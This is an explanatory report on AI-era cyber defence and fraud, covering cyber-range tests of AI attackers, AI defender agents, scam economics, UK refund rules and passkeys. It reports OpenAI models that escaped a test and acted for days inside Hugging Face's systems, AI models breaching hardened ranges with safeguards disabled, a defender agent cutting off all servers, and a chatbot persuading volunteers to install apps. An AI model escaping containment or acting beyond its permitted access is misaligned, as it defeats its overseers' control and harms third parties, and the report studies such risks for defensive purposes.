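The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations in December to reduce what they expose to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But a public website has to stay reachable, and an attacker who gets in by phishing can still attack internal services. Backups need protection too, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete any copy those rights cover. An owner who has never practised restoring the data may also find out too late that the copy is unusable.

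Owners also have to know which machines they have. Equifax relied on employees to remember what software ran where. Years before the theft, an audit had found eight deficiencies in its patching and recommended an accurate inventory, but Equifax had not carried out the recommendations.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

These six defences limit what an attacker can do with a flaw. Memory-safe programming languages prevent one large class of flaws, which includes the FreeBSD flaw that AISLE tested. In C, data that is too long for its reserved space overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses the data carefully can take over the program. In Rust, a memory-safe language, the program checks the length and stops if the data won't fit, so the attacker can at most cause a crash. Rust can't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, and programmers can bypass some of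 its checks in marked sections of code.

Google has used Rust in its Android operating system for several years. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and Google reported in November 2025 that the share had fallen below 20%. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. Google estimated 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. People have had less time to search the newer Rust code for flaws, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

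Google achieved most of this by writing new code in Rust and leaving the old code alone, which avoids most of the cost of converting it. It argued that flaws are concentrated in recent code, because people gradually find and fix those in older code. Now that models are finding flaws that went unnoticed for decades, old code looks less safe than Google suggested.

Converting old code takes a lot of work because the new version has to behave like the old one, including in ways that other programs rely on. The maintainers also have to know the new language. Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that AI systems struggled much more to rework old code than to write new code. Better models have probably made conversion easier since then, but someone still has to check the result and get users to install it.

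### Test networks with nobody defending them

Much of the evidence on AI attackers comes from networks that nobody was monitoring. AISI's earlier ranges were like this and also lacked defensive tools, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A model could therefore scan every machine, guess passwords and start again after each failure. On a monitored network, any of these actions might end the attack, so the results probably overstate what the same behaviour would achieve there. The results also can't show how well a model would do if it tried to stay hidden, because the models tested had no reason to try.

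On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a better-protected range with no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy simulates a research company whose office, management and research systems are separate. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

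*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

A router that divided the network was misconfigured, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the test easier than AISI intended, but real networks have such mistakes too. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation.

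Zero Energy still had no security team and no human or AI response to alarms. The result is strong evidence against relying on preventive controls alone, but it doesn't show whether a team with 15 hours to react would have stopped the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which anyone can do with open weights. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, attackers could download a model with similar skills by about mid-2027.

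A team can respond only if something alerts it. When AISI ran AI agents on a copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and carried out thousands of actions. According to the policy group Aspen Digital, safeguards on closed models then stopped them from helping Hugging Face analyse the attack. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

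### Networks with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of responding to attacks by running the same attacks with and without defending AI agents, which could change firewall rules, stop programs and replace passwords. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6 and had an hour to collect "flags", markers that stand for stolen data.

| Machines with a defender | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
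|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine achieved little because the attacker used the same flaw on another. A single agent with control over every machine stopped the attack completely, for less than $3 in model fees when it used Opus 4.6. But on the larger network, the agents did this by blocking incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. The test counted stolen flags but not lost service, so it did not penalise a defence that would lock a hospital's doctors out of their patients' records.

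The trials on more realistic commercial ranges gave mixed results. The defenders had full knowledge of the network and 30 minutes to prepare. On a military intelligence range, the defender cut the number of machines the attacker controlled from all 16 to none. On a company network, an Opus 4.6 defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster there, but early detection didn't help because the model failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or the company that runs the commercial ranges, so both firms have an interest in the results.

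People may still be better than automated defenders at avoiding unnecessary disruption. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared the two and found that human operators were best at avoiding false alerts, which kept costs low. Defenders have to avoid disruption because their agents must keep the business running, while an attacker's agent can break things without harming its owner. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

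### Organisations that relied on being ignored

Even simple defences need staff and money. Murphy and Stone call organisations "trailing-edge" if they invest little in security, depend on old software and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication.

Murphy and Stone argue that most such organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose a small firm would pay $20,000 to recover its files and an attack has a 5% chance of success. The attacker would earn $1,000 on average, so the attack isn't worth trying if it takes $3,000 worth of a skilled person's time. It becomes profitable if an AI agent can do it for $200, even though the firm's defences are no worse than before.

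AI also lets less skilled people carry out attacks, and it may remove the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify attackers. Attackers can find exposed machines and exploit new flaws sooner, so matching today's best defenders may not be enough.

A firm could still wait until after an attack to spend money. Murphy and Stone object that if many firms are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few security specialists, and that replacing old systems can take years. Much of the damage also falls on other people. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread by itself between Windows machines that lacked a two-month-old patch, disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

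WannaCry also shows a limit to the economic argument. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, or roughly a dollar per machine. Cheap attacks on poor targets may earn too little to attract many criminals, but they can still do a lot of damage, and some attackers aren't after money.

The predicted rise in attacks may have begun. In September, observers had not seen attacks increase in line with the record number of patches. By late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and linked it partly to cheap, capable open models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The agency gave no count in that warning, so the size of the increase is unclear.

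### Moving the work to someone who can do it

A small firm can hand much of its security work to a cloud provider, which installs patches and can afford a security team. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a US think tank, suggests that this may already be reducing the risk to small businesses, though their connections to the provider remain a weak point. Water and electricity utilities can't move their pumps and switches to the cloud. Many run old control systems that need custom solutions, and CSIS expects the upgrades to be expensive.

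Manufacturers can protect customers who do nothing. If the database machines in the test network had come with unique passwords, the attacker would not have had an easy route to full control of all of them. CSIS wants the US government to set minimum security requirements for the software it buys, which would give suppliers a reason to improve their products.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes such improvements a legal duty for most products with digital elements. Manufacturers must ship them with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The law entered into force in December 2024. Under its original timetable, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet most other requirements from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet the security requirements only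 if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, so millions of existing devices could stay as they are.

Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue a company that loses their data if it failed to follow reasonable security practices, with a minimum standard set by law. This suits a company like Equifax, which paid at least $380 million in compensation, better than a water utility, where an attack can cut off the supply without exposing any personal data. Murphy and Stone concede that the threat of lawsuits may not change the behaviour of small organisations, for which they propose subsidised security audits.

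Public money could also pay for tools, but Aspen Digital warns that AI scanners are of little use to organisations without people who can judge the findings. It suggests working through local support networks, such as university cybersecurity clinics. These proposals address the skills shortage more directly than free access to a model would, though neither Aspen Digital nor CSIS gives figures for how many attacks they would prevent.

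After researchers discovered the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed in 2014, owners of some industrial control systems and network devices had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to build the fix into its product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the fix never came. The owner of a device that will never be patched can disconnect it, put it behind another machine that filters its traffic, or replace it.

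## Stopping scam payments at banks, telecoms and platforms

In many frauds, the scammer persuades the victim to take the decisive step, such as making a bank transfer. The scammer doesn't need to break into anything, and a password check doesn't help because the real account holder is logging in. Defences therefore have to work in the phone network, on the online platform, and at the banks that send and receive the money.

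### The four steps of a scam

A scam of this kind has four steps: contact, persuasion, payment and cash-out. In romance-baiting, the scammer makes contact with a "wrong number" text or a message on a dating site. Persuasion takes weeks or months of daily chat, in which the scammer poses as a friend or partner who knows about investing. The victim then pays into a fake investment platform, which shows early gains and often allows small withdrawals to build confidence. To cash out, the scammers move the money through a chain of transactions until nobody can recover it.

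Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% contacted and persuaded targets, mainly by typing scripted messages. The other 13% managed the business, took over once a target was ready to pay, laundered the money and ran the technology.

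Language models can write many of the messages that a scam requires. In an experiment, 22 volunteers each chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). The sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers would probably have done better. Still, the experiment shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week and then persuade some people to do what it asked.

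Gangs already use models as assistants. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish or translate messages or draft replies. They reported no case in which a model ran the whole persuasion stage alone, and said that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model by the message. That cost advantage is shrinking, since the university phishing experiment produced tailored emails with open-weight models for three cents each. Safeguards on the models offer little protection here. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because nearly every message looks like ordinary kindness.

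There is less evidence on how much AI has increased the number of scams. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the security firm BioCatch reports that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. BioCatch sells fraud detection, and its count doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

AI does much less to reduce the cost of payment and cash-out. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff handle the final step of extracting the money because a mistake there wastes weeks of work. A model also cannot receive a bank transfer by itself, so the gang needs an account, and a bank can refuse to open the account or can freeze or report it.

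### Why scammers need other people's accounts

The case for defending the cash-out step is older than language models. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why criminals with millions of stolen bank passwords didn't empty millions of accounts. They answered that a stolen password generally lets a thief make only transfers that the bank can later reverse. So the thief sends the money to a mule, who withdraws it and forwards it irreversibly. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. A thief with a thousand passwords and two mules can therefore rob only as many accounts as the two mules can handle. Their paper *Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that recruiting mules is the bottleneck in online fraud.

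Their argument concerns stolen passwords under American rules, which guarantee customers a refund. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the bank can't simply cancel a transfer that its customer made, so the scammer doesn't need a mule to make it final. But the scammer still needs accounts that don't lead the police to the gang, and has to replace them as banks close them. British banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to UK Finance.

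Levchenko and colleagues found an even narrower bottleneck in *Click Trajectories*, their 2011 study of the business behind spam. They bought medicines, fake luxury goods and software advertised in spam emails and traced which banks processed the card payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Sellers could replace a blocked web address within hours for a few dollars, but finding a new bank willing to take their card payments took far more time and trouble.

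Today's scammers have more places to receive money than spam pharmacies did, because almost any personal account can receive a transfer, while few banks would process the pharmacies' card payments. Even so, scam payments are concentrated at certain firms. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compared scam money as a share of all the money each payment firm received in 2023. The worst firms' shares were 25 to 40 times those of the best. Scammers evidently find it much easier to get or keep accounts at some firms than at others, and those firms can make it harder.

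### Checks before, during and after a payment

Suppose a customer sets up a transfer of £2,000 to someone they have never paid before. A bank can intervene at several points.

1. **Payee-name matching.** The sending bank asks the receiving bank whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the account, and shows the answer before the customer confirms.
2. **Risk scoring.** Software compares the payment with the customer's habits and with known scams. It may consider the amount, the age of the payee's account and how the customer is using the app.
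3. **Warnings and questions.** If the score is high, the app asks what the payment is for and describes the scam that fits the answer. In the riskiest cases, a specialist phones the customer.
4. **Delay.** The bank holds the payment while it investigates. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to take up to 72 hours longer than usual when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.
5. **Screening of the receiving account.** The other bank looks for signs of a mule, such as a new account that receives money from strangers and empties within minutes.
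6. **Tracing and freezing.** If the victim reports the scam, the banks follow the money through later accounts and freeze what remains.

Attempts to recover scam payments come too late for most of the money. In the first year of the UK's refund scheme, sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. British transfers arrive almost instantly, and a money mule can forward the money before the victim suspects a scam.

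Name matching works against only some scams. If a criminal intercepts a builder's email and substitutes new bank details, the name on the account probably won't match the builder's, and the customer can stop the payment. The check doesn't help a customer who trusts a dishonest seller, because the name will match. UK Finance, which represents the banks, reports figures for these two kinds of scam separately.

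| UK losses to APP fraud | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payments: false invoices, and scammers posing as a boss, bank, police force or other organisation | £220m | £160m | £139m |
| Payments to a dishonest payee: goods, investments, romance and advance fees | £201m | £324m | £437m |

Losses from redirected payments fell by more than a third over five years, while losses to dishonest payees more than doubled. The largest British banks introduced name matching in 2020, which may explain part of the decline but not all of it. Losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff rose from £91 million to £137 million in 2021, when name matching already covered most transfers, and fell only afterwards. UK Finance attributes much of that later fall to warnings and publicity that taught customers what a real bank would never ask.

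Warnings are less effective when the victim trusts the payee. UK Finance notes that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay despite a warning. These scams also tend to start with small payments that look normal, and by the time the amounts grow, the payee is familiar. Romance scams in 2025 averaged 9.7 payments. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that they often have to talk to the customer directly to break the scammer's "spell".

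Bank staff can sometimes stop a scam by talking to the customer at the counter. Under the UK's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police while the customer is still there. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their branch for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers and were waiting outside in a van. The scheme prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025 from about 12,000 emergency calls, or nearly £5,000 a call. However, victims made only 1% of scam payments in branches that year, compared with 79% through mobile apps.

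### Fifty thousand honest payments for 400 scams

Scam payments are so rare that any detector will have low precision. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 500 are scams, and its software catches 80% of the scams while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It flags 400 scams and about 50,000 honest payments, so only 0.8% of the flagged payments are scams. The assumed rarity is realistic, since Frontier Economics found about £116 of scams in every £1 million sent through the UK's main instant payment system after the country introduced mandatory refunds.

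Refusing every flagged payment would stop 125 honest ones for each scam. Phoning the customers instead may be worthwhile. If each call takes ten minutes and staff cost £25 an hour, checking all 50,400 flagged payments would cost £210,000. The average scam payment in the UK in 2025 was about £1,110, so the 400 scams among them would take about £444,000. If the callers talk half of the victims out of paying, they prevent about £222,000 in losses, only £12,000 more than the calls cost. An on-screen warning costs almost nothing, but customers who see many false warnings may learn to dismiss them.

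Adding a second source of information can improve precision far more than slightly improving the score. Suppose a second, independent check keeps 90% of the flagged scams and only 2% of the flagged honest payments. The flagged payments then include 360 scams and about 1,000 honest payments, and precision rises to 26%. Mobile networks are one such source. Through Scams Signal, a British scheme, they tell banks in real time about signs of a scam, such as the customer being on a phone call while making the payment. The receiving bank is another source, since it may know that the payee opened the account last week.

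Banks share less of this data than they could. Payment firms gave Frontier Economics three reasons: shared data is useful only once most firms take part, small firms pay proportionally more to join, and attempts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. UK Finance's intelligence unit circulated 929,000 records in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million, or about £5 a record. A record passed on after a scam is over is probably worth much less than a signal that arrives while the customer is still deciding whether to pay.

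### Calls, texts and advertisements

A bank sees a scam only in its last minutes, after the victim has been persuaded, but telecoms companies and platforms can act earlier. Phone networks can block calls from abroad that display a domestic number, and can check who is entitled to send texts under a company's name. Singapore requires organisations to register the sender names they use, and phones there label texts from unregistered names as likely scams. These controls stop scammers from impersonating a bank, but they don't block a friendly text from an unknown number.

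On platforms, the main targets are advertisements and sellers' accounts. UK Finance reports that when banks and one large platform tested using the banks' intelligence to screen adverts, detection of fraudulent ones rose by 30%. The benefit depends on the starting rate, which UK Finance doesn't give. A rise from 10% to 13% would leave most of the fraudulent adverts running, whereas a rise from 60% to 78% would catch nearly half of those previously missed.

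Marketplaces could also change how people pay. In a typical purchase scam, the seller persuades the buyer to pay by bank transfer instead of through the site's secure payment system. UK Finance wants the law to require marketplaces to verify sellers and offer protected payments. If the marketplace holds the money until the goods arrive, a seller who has no goods gains nothing, however convincing the advert was. Romance-baiting gangs avoid platform controls in a similar way, by moving promising targets to an encrypted messaging app early on, so the platform has little time to notice a fake profile.

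Figures on where scams start support more effort at this stage, with some caveats. Victims' reports suggest that 66% of British APP cases in 2025 began online and 17% through phone calls or texts. The online cases were mostly small, so online and telecoms scams each accounted for around 30% of the money lost. Telecoms' share of losses fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. Call and text blocking may explain some of this fall, but the share of losses with an unknown origin rose from 4% to 24% over the same years, and some of those scams may well have begun with a call. Telecoms' share rose to 33% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

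Banks' argument about incentives is sound, even though they have an obvious interest in pointing to other industries. A UK bank that misses a scam may have to refund the customer, whereas a platform earns money from running a fraudulent advert and loses revenue if it blocks an honest advertiser. Unless the law changes these costs, platforms have a financial reason to set their filters loosely enough to miss scams, and banks have one to set theirs strictly enough to stop honest payments.

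### Who pays when the checks fail

Governments have divided the losses in different ways.

| | Who can have to pay | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | The sending and receiving firms, half each, up to £85,000 a claim | Domestic transfers that the victim authorised |
| EU, rules agreed in November 2025 | The customer's bank; a platform may have to repay the bank if it left reported fraud online | Mainly scams in which the criminal poses as the bank |
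| Australia, law passed in February 2025 | Any bank, telecoms company or platform that failed in its duties | Scams in general, but only where a company broke the rules |
| Singapore, since December 2024 | The bank if it failed in its duties, otherwise the telecoms company if it failed, otherwise the customer | Phishing in which the victim did not authorise the payment |

The British rule is the simplest for victims, who don't have to prove that a bank did anything wrong. It also gives receiving firms a reason to look for money mules; they had little reason to do so when only the victim's bank paid refunds. But phone companies and platforms pay nothing. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers all three industries and allows large fines, but a victim may have to show which company failed, and the detailed duties depend on codes for each industry. Singapore's framework excludes romance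 and investment scams because the victims authorise those payments.

Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for 30 days, and to extend the order, if they believe the person is about to pay a scammer and won't listen to warnings. This is the strongest protection for such victims, but it takes away people's control of their own money based on someone else's judgement. It therefore suits a few extreme cases better than the 50,000 flags in the example above.

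It is too early to judge most of these schemes by national losses. Singapore's scam losses fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million, before police had the power to restrict accounts. Australia's fell by 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, the year before its law passed. Both countries were already running other anti-scam campaigns, and comparisons of losses before and after the new laws will have to account for these earlier declines.

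Banks in the euro area have had to offer payee-name matching since October 2025. The Payments Association (2026) cites a report from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank that put fraudulent credit transfers at €2.5 billion, with losses of €2.2 billion. In Ireland, fraudulent payments rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). Name matching was in force for less than three months of that year, so the Irish figure can't show whether it works. British experience suggests that name matching will reduce redirected payments but have little effect on investment scams.

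### Whether refunds reduced fraud in the UK

The UK has the best evidence, but its two main sources appear to contradict each other. UK Finance reports that losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Frontier Economics found that they fell by about 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year, in the year after mandatory refunds began.

Much of the contradiction arises because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance assigns a scam to the period in which the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics assigns it to the day of the payment. If someone paid into a fake investment in early 2024 and noticed only in 2025, the payment would count towards the 2025 rise in UK Finance's figures, although it was made before the refund rule existed. When Frontier Economics sorted its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, its levels and trends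 were broadly similar to UK Finance's.

Payment dates are better for judging a policy, but many victims of recent scams hadn't yet come forward when the data was collected in December 2025. Frontier Economics therefore counted only scams reported within six months, for both periods. The comparison is fair for scams that people notice quickly, but it provides little information about slow investment scams, the category with the largest losses.

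The 21% fall may also reflect changes other than the rule. The rule took effect for every firm on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics instead compared the months after October 2024 with April to December 2023, allowing for a yearly peak in summer. Its result includes the effect of anything else that changed between the two periods. The PSR's announcement says that fraud fell by £73 million "due to the policy", which is more than the evaluation can establish.

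The pattern across firms is the best evidence that refunds helped. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size had the most to lose under the rule, and they reduced their rates by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least reduced theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. One firm that had not previously signed up to voluntary refunds said the new liability led its chief executive to review all its fraud controls. It added software to score payments, a way to hold risky ones and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

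Chance would have produced part of this pattern, because firms with unusually bad or good results in 2023 were likely to be closer to the average in 2025. But chance is unlikely to explain reductions of more than half at all five of the worst firms, especially when the firms describe what they changed and why.

More recent figures raise the question of whether the fall lasted. Business Quarter reports APP losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, and 138,345 cases, up 25%. Working backwards from these percentages and the 2025 totals gives a rough picture of each half-year:

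| UK APP fraud, by date the claim closed | Losses | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | About £259m | About 111,000 |
| July to December 2025 | About £317m | About 137,000 |
| January to June 2026 | £316m | 138,345 |

Losses and cases jumped in mid-2025 and have been level since. Slow reporting explains less of this jump than of the rise in investment losses, because about 69% of cases in 2026 were purchase scams, which buyers notice as soon as the goods fail to arrive. Frontier Economics also found that the number of scam payments, mostly small ones, rose again in spring and summer 2025. The refund rule may have reduced the large losses for which firms were most liable while having less effect on small, frequent scams. UK Finance's figures can't confirm this or rule it out, because they also include business and international payments outside the scheme.

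Even on the favourable estimate, the gains are modest. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and administration, so a £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Still, the scheme does more than the "expensive refund mechanism" label used by critics quoted in Payment Expert (2026) suggests. The total amount that firms refunded didn't change, because losses fell while the average share that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

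### Where the losses may have moved

When one kind of payment becomes harder to exploit, scammers can switch to one the British scheme doesn't cover. The scheme excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, as the consumer group Which? points out, transfers between two customers of the same bank.

International payments show the clearest sign of displacement. Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' scam losses on these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. This £39 million increase is more than half the £73 million fall in domestic fraud. If the refund rule caused the whole increase, and slow-to-report scams fell as much as others, the scheme's net benefit would shrink to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Nobody knows how much of the increase the rule caused. Scam payments between accounts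 at the same bank nearly quadrupled in number in 2025, but were worth only £9 million.

Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, an estimate scaled up from 13 firms. They had been growing since the second quarter of 2023, before the rule was final, so the general spread of cryptocurrency probably accounts for part of the rise. Many of these payments are already in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting them again would count them twice.

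Scam payments made in cryptocurrency can get past several of these checks. The victim usually opens an account at a genuine exchange in their own name, so the name matches and the receiving account is not a mule's. The victim then buys coins and sends them to the scammer. The sending bank can question the first transfer and the exchange can hold the second, but once the scammer has the coins, no bank can recall the money. The exchange plays the role of the receiving bank in these scams, but the British rule does not require it to pay half.

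There is little sign that fraud has shifted to cards. Losses on British cards were almost unchanged in 2025, at £595 million, while the number of cases rose by 11%. In the first half of 2026, unauthorised fraud of all kinds fell by 2% in value and 17% in number. Criminals trick card customers into revealing one-time passcodes, but the average loss from a fraudulent remote card purchase has fallen from £300 to £132 in ten years. Limits on each transaction seem to have made this kind of fraud less profitable but no less common.

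It is harder to find out whether gangs have turned from British victims to people in other countries. Ireland's losses rose while Britain tightened its rules, but Britain's reported losses rose too. Language models make such a shift easier, because a gang that chats through one can target speakers of another language at almost no cost, whereas it used to need new staff for each new market.

### Honest payments and careless customers

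Stricter checks delay some honest people. Firms told Frontier Economics that the extra friction falls mainly on risky payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad, and on customers who might be vulnerable or acting as money mules. Use of the instant payment system has kept growing, but this is weak evidence that most people haven't been put off, because someone whose house deposit is held for three days may be furious and still use the system the next week. Frontier Economics could not quantify the harm from payment friction or from difficulty in getting banking services. Banks publish how much fraud they stop, and it would help if they also published how many legitimate payments they held to stop it.

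The other worry is that people who expect a refund will stop being careful, or will invent scams to claim one. The PSR (2026) reported that firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost in eligible scams in the first 18 months, and found no indication that people had become significantly less cautious. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been too careless, and 0.5% because the customer had made the claim up.

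These low rates are less reassuring than they look. Firms say the standard for carelessness is hard to apply, even when they think a customer has ignored it. They also apply it very differently, with one firm rejecting more than a quarter of its claims for carelessness and others rejecting none. Some firms also suspect more false claims than they can prove.

A better reason to doubt the objection is that few people know about the refunds, and people can't rely on a refund they've never heard of. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. Awareness may grow, so the question is worth revisiting in a few years. But victims of romance and investment scams don't usually consider whether they'd get a refund before they pay, because they don't believe they are being robbed.

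## Checking who someone is when voices, faces and documents can be faked

Payment checks depend on knowing who is at the other end. A bank can't keep out money mules if it opens accounts for anyone with a convincing forged licence, and a company can't protect its money if its finance staff obey anyone who sounds like the boss. Identity checks serve three purposes. At login, they establish whether someone is the existing account holder. At enrolment, they establish whether a new customer is a real person and the owner of the documents shown. On a call or in a meeting, they establish whether the other person is who they claim to be. Login is best placed to withstand fakes, because its strongest checks don't use a voice, a face or anything else that a model can imitate.

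### Login with a key that works only on the real site

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. When a customer sets one up with a bank, their phone creates the pair, gives the bank the public key, keeps the private key and records the bank's web address. Each login then has five steps:

1. The bank's site sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser reports the address of the page, and the phone looks for a passkey that belongs to it.
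3. The customer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The phone uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

Suppose a phishing email leads the customer to a perfect copy of the bank's page at a slightly different address. The phone has no passkey for that address, so it signs nothing, even if the attacker passes on a genuine challenge from the bank. The customer doesn't have to notice the fake. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, quotes a draft definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under which a phishing-resistant login must be safe "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber".

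A code sent by text message doesn't meet this test. A victim who types the code into the fake page gives it to the attacker, who enters it on the real page before it expires. ScrambleID, a company in the login business, points out that attackers can also use a SIM swap to move the victim's phone number to a SIM card they hold.

Working with two American universities, Google measured the difference in a year-long study, which *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) summarises. The study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million users, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. Tripwire gives the results for three kinds of extra check, including a security key, a small device that signs challenges as a passkey does.

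| Extra check at login | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are seven years old. Those for codes and prompts are probably too high today, because attackers have had time to automate the relaying of codes. The figure for security keys should have held up better, because it depends on how the keys work, not on how skilled the attackers were.

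Passkeys have since brought this protection to ordinary phones. The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion were in use, and 75% of the 11,000 consumers it surveyed had enabled at least one. The survey was online, so it probably missed many people who rarely log in to anything. Adoption was lower in 2025 data from nine large firms, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On average, 93% of a firm's accounts could have had a passkey, but only 36% did, according to the FIDO Alliance's index.

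Neither figure shows how many accounts have stopped accepting passwords. If an account accepts both a passkey and a password, an attacker can ask the user for the password, and the passkey protects only users who refuse to type it. NIST requires services that need high confidence in their users to offer a phishing-resistant option, but users can still choose a weaker one.

### Ways around a strong login

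Passkeys push attackers towards the parts of an account that don't use them, most obviously account recovery. Services need another way in for honest users, who lose phones and forget things. TechRadar's *Google proves that recovery numbers are crucial for account security* reports a Google experiment in which 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when challenged and 34% couldn't recall their secondary email address. If the other way in is an emailed link, the account is only as safe as the email account. Copying passkeys between a person's devices through a cloud account makes the passkeys harder to lose, but anyone who takes over the cloud account may get them all.

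Attackers can also bypass the login check by stealing a session token, the string of characters a site gives the browser after login to keep the user logged in from page to page. Malicious software on the user's computer can copy the token, and the attacker can then use it on another computer. A site can limit the damage by making tokens expire sooner, tying them to one device, and asking for the passkey again before a payment or a change of contact details.

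The easiest way into a company's accounts may be through its help desk. An attacker calls, claims to be an employee with a broken phone and asks for a new login method. Cloned voices make this easier, and help desk agents are under pressure to agree because their job is to get people back into their accounts. If the agent agrees, the company has replaced a cryptographic check with a judgement about a voice, so help desks need the same rules as finance departments.

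### Documents and faces at enrolment

A new customer has no passkey yet, so the bank has to start with documents. In a typical remote check, the customer photographs an identity card and then films their own face. Software examines the card for signs of forgery, compares the face with the card's photo and runs a liveness test, which is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. Active tests require a movement such as turning the head, while passive ones only analyse the picture.

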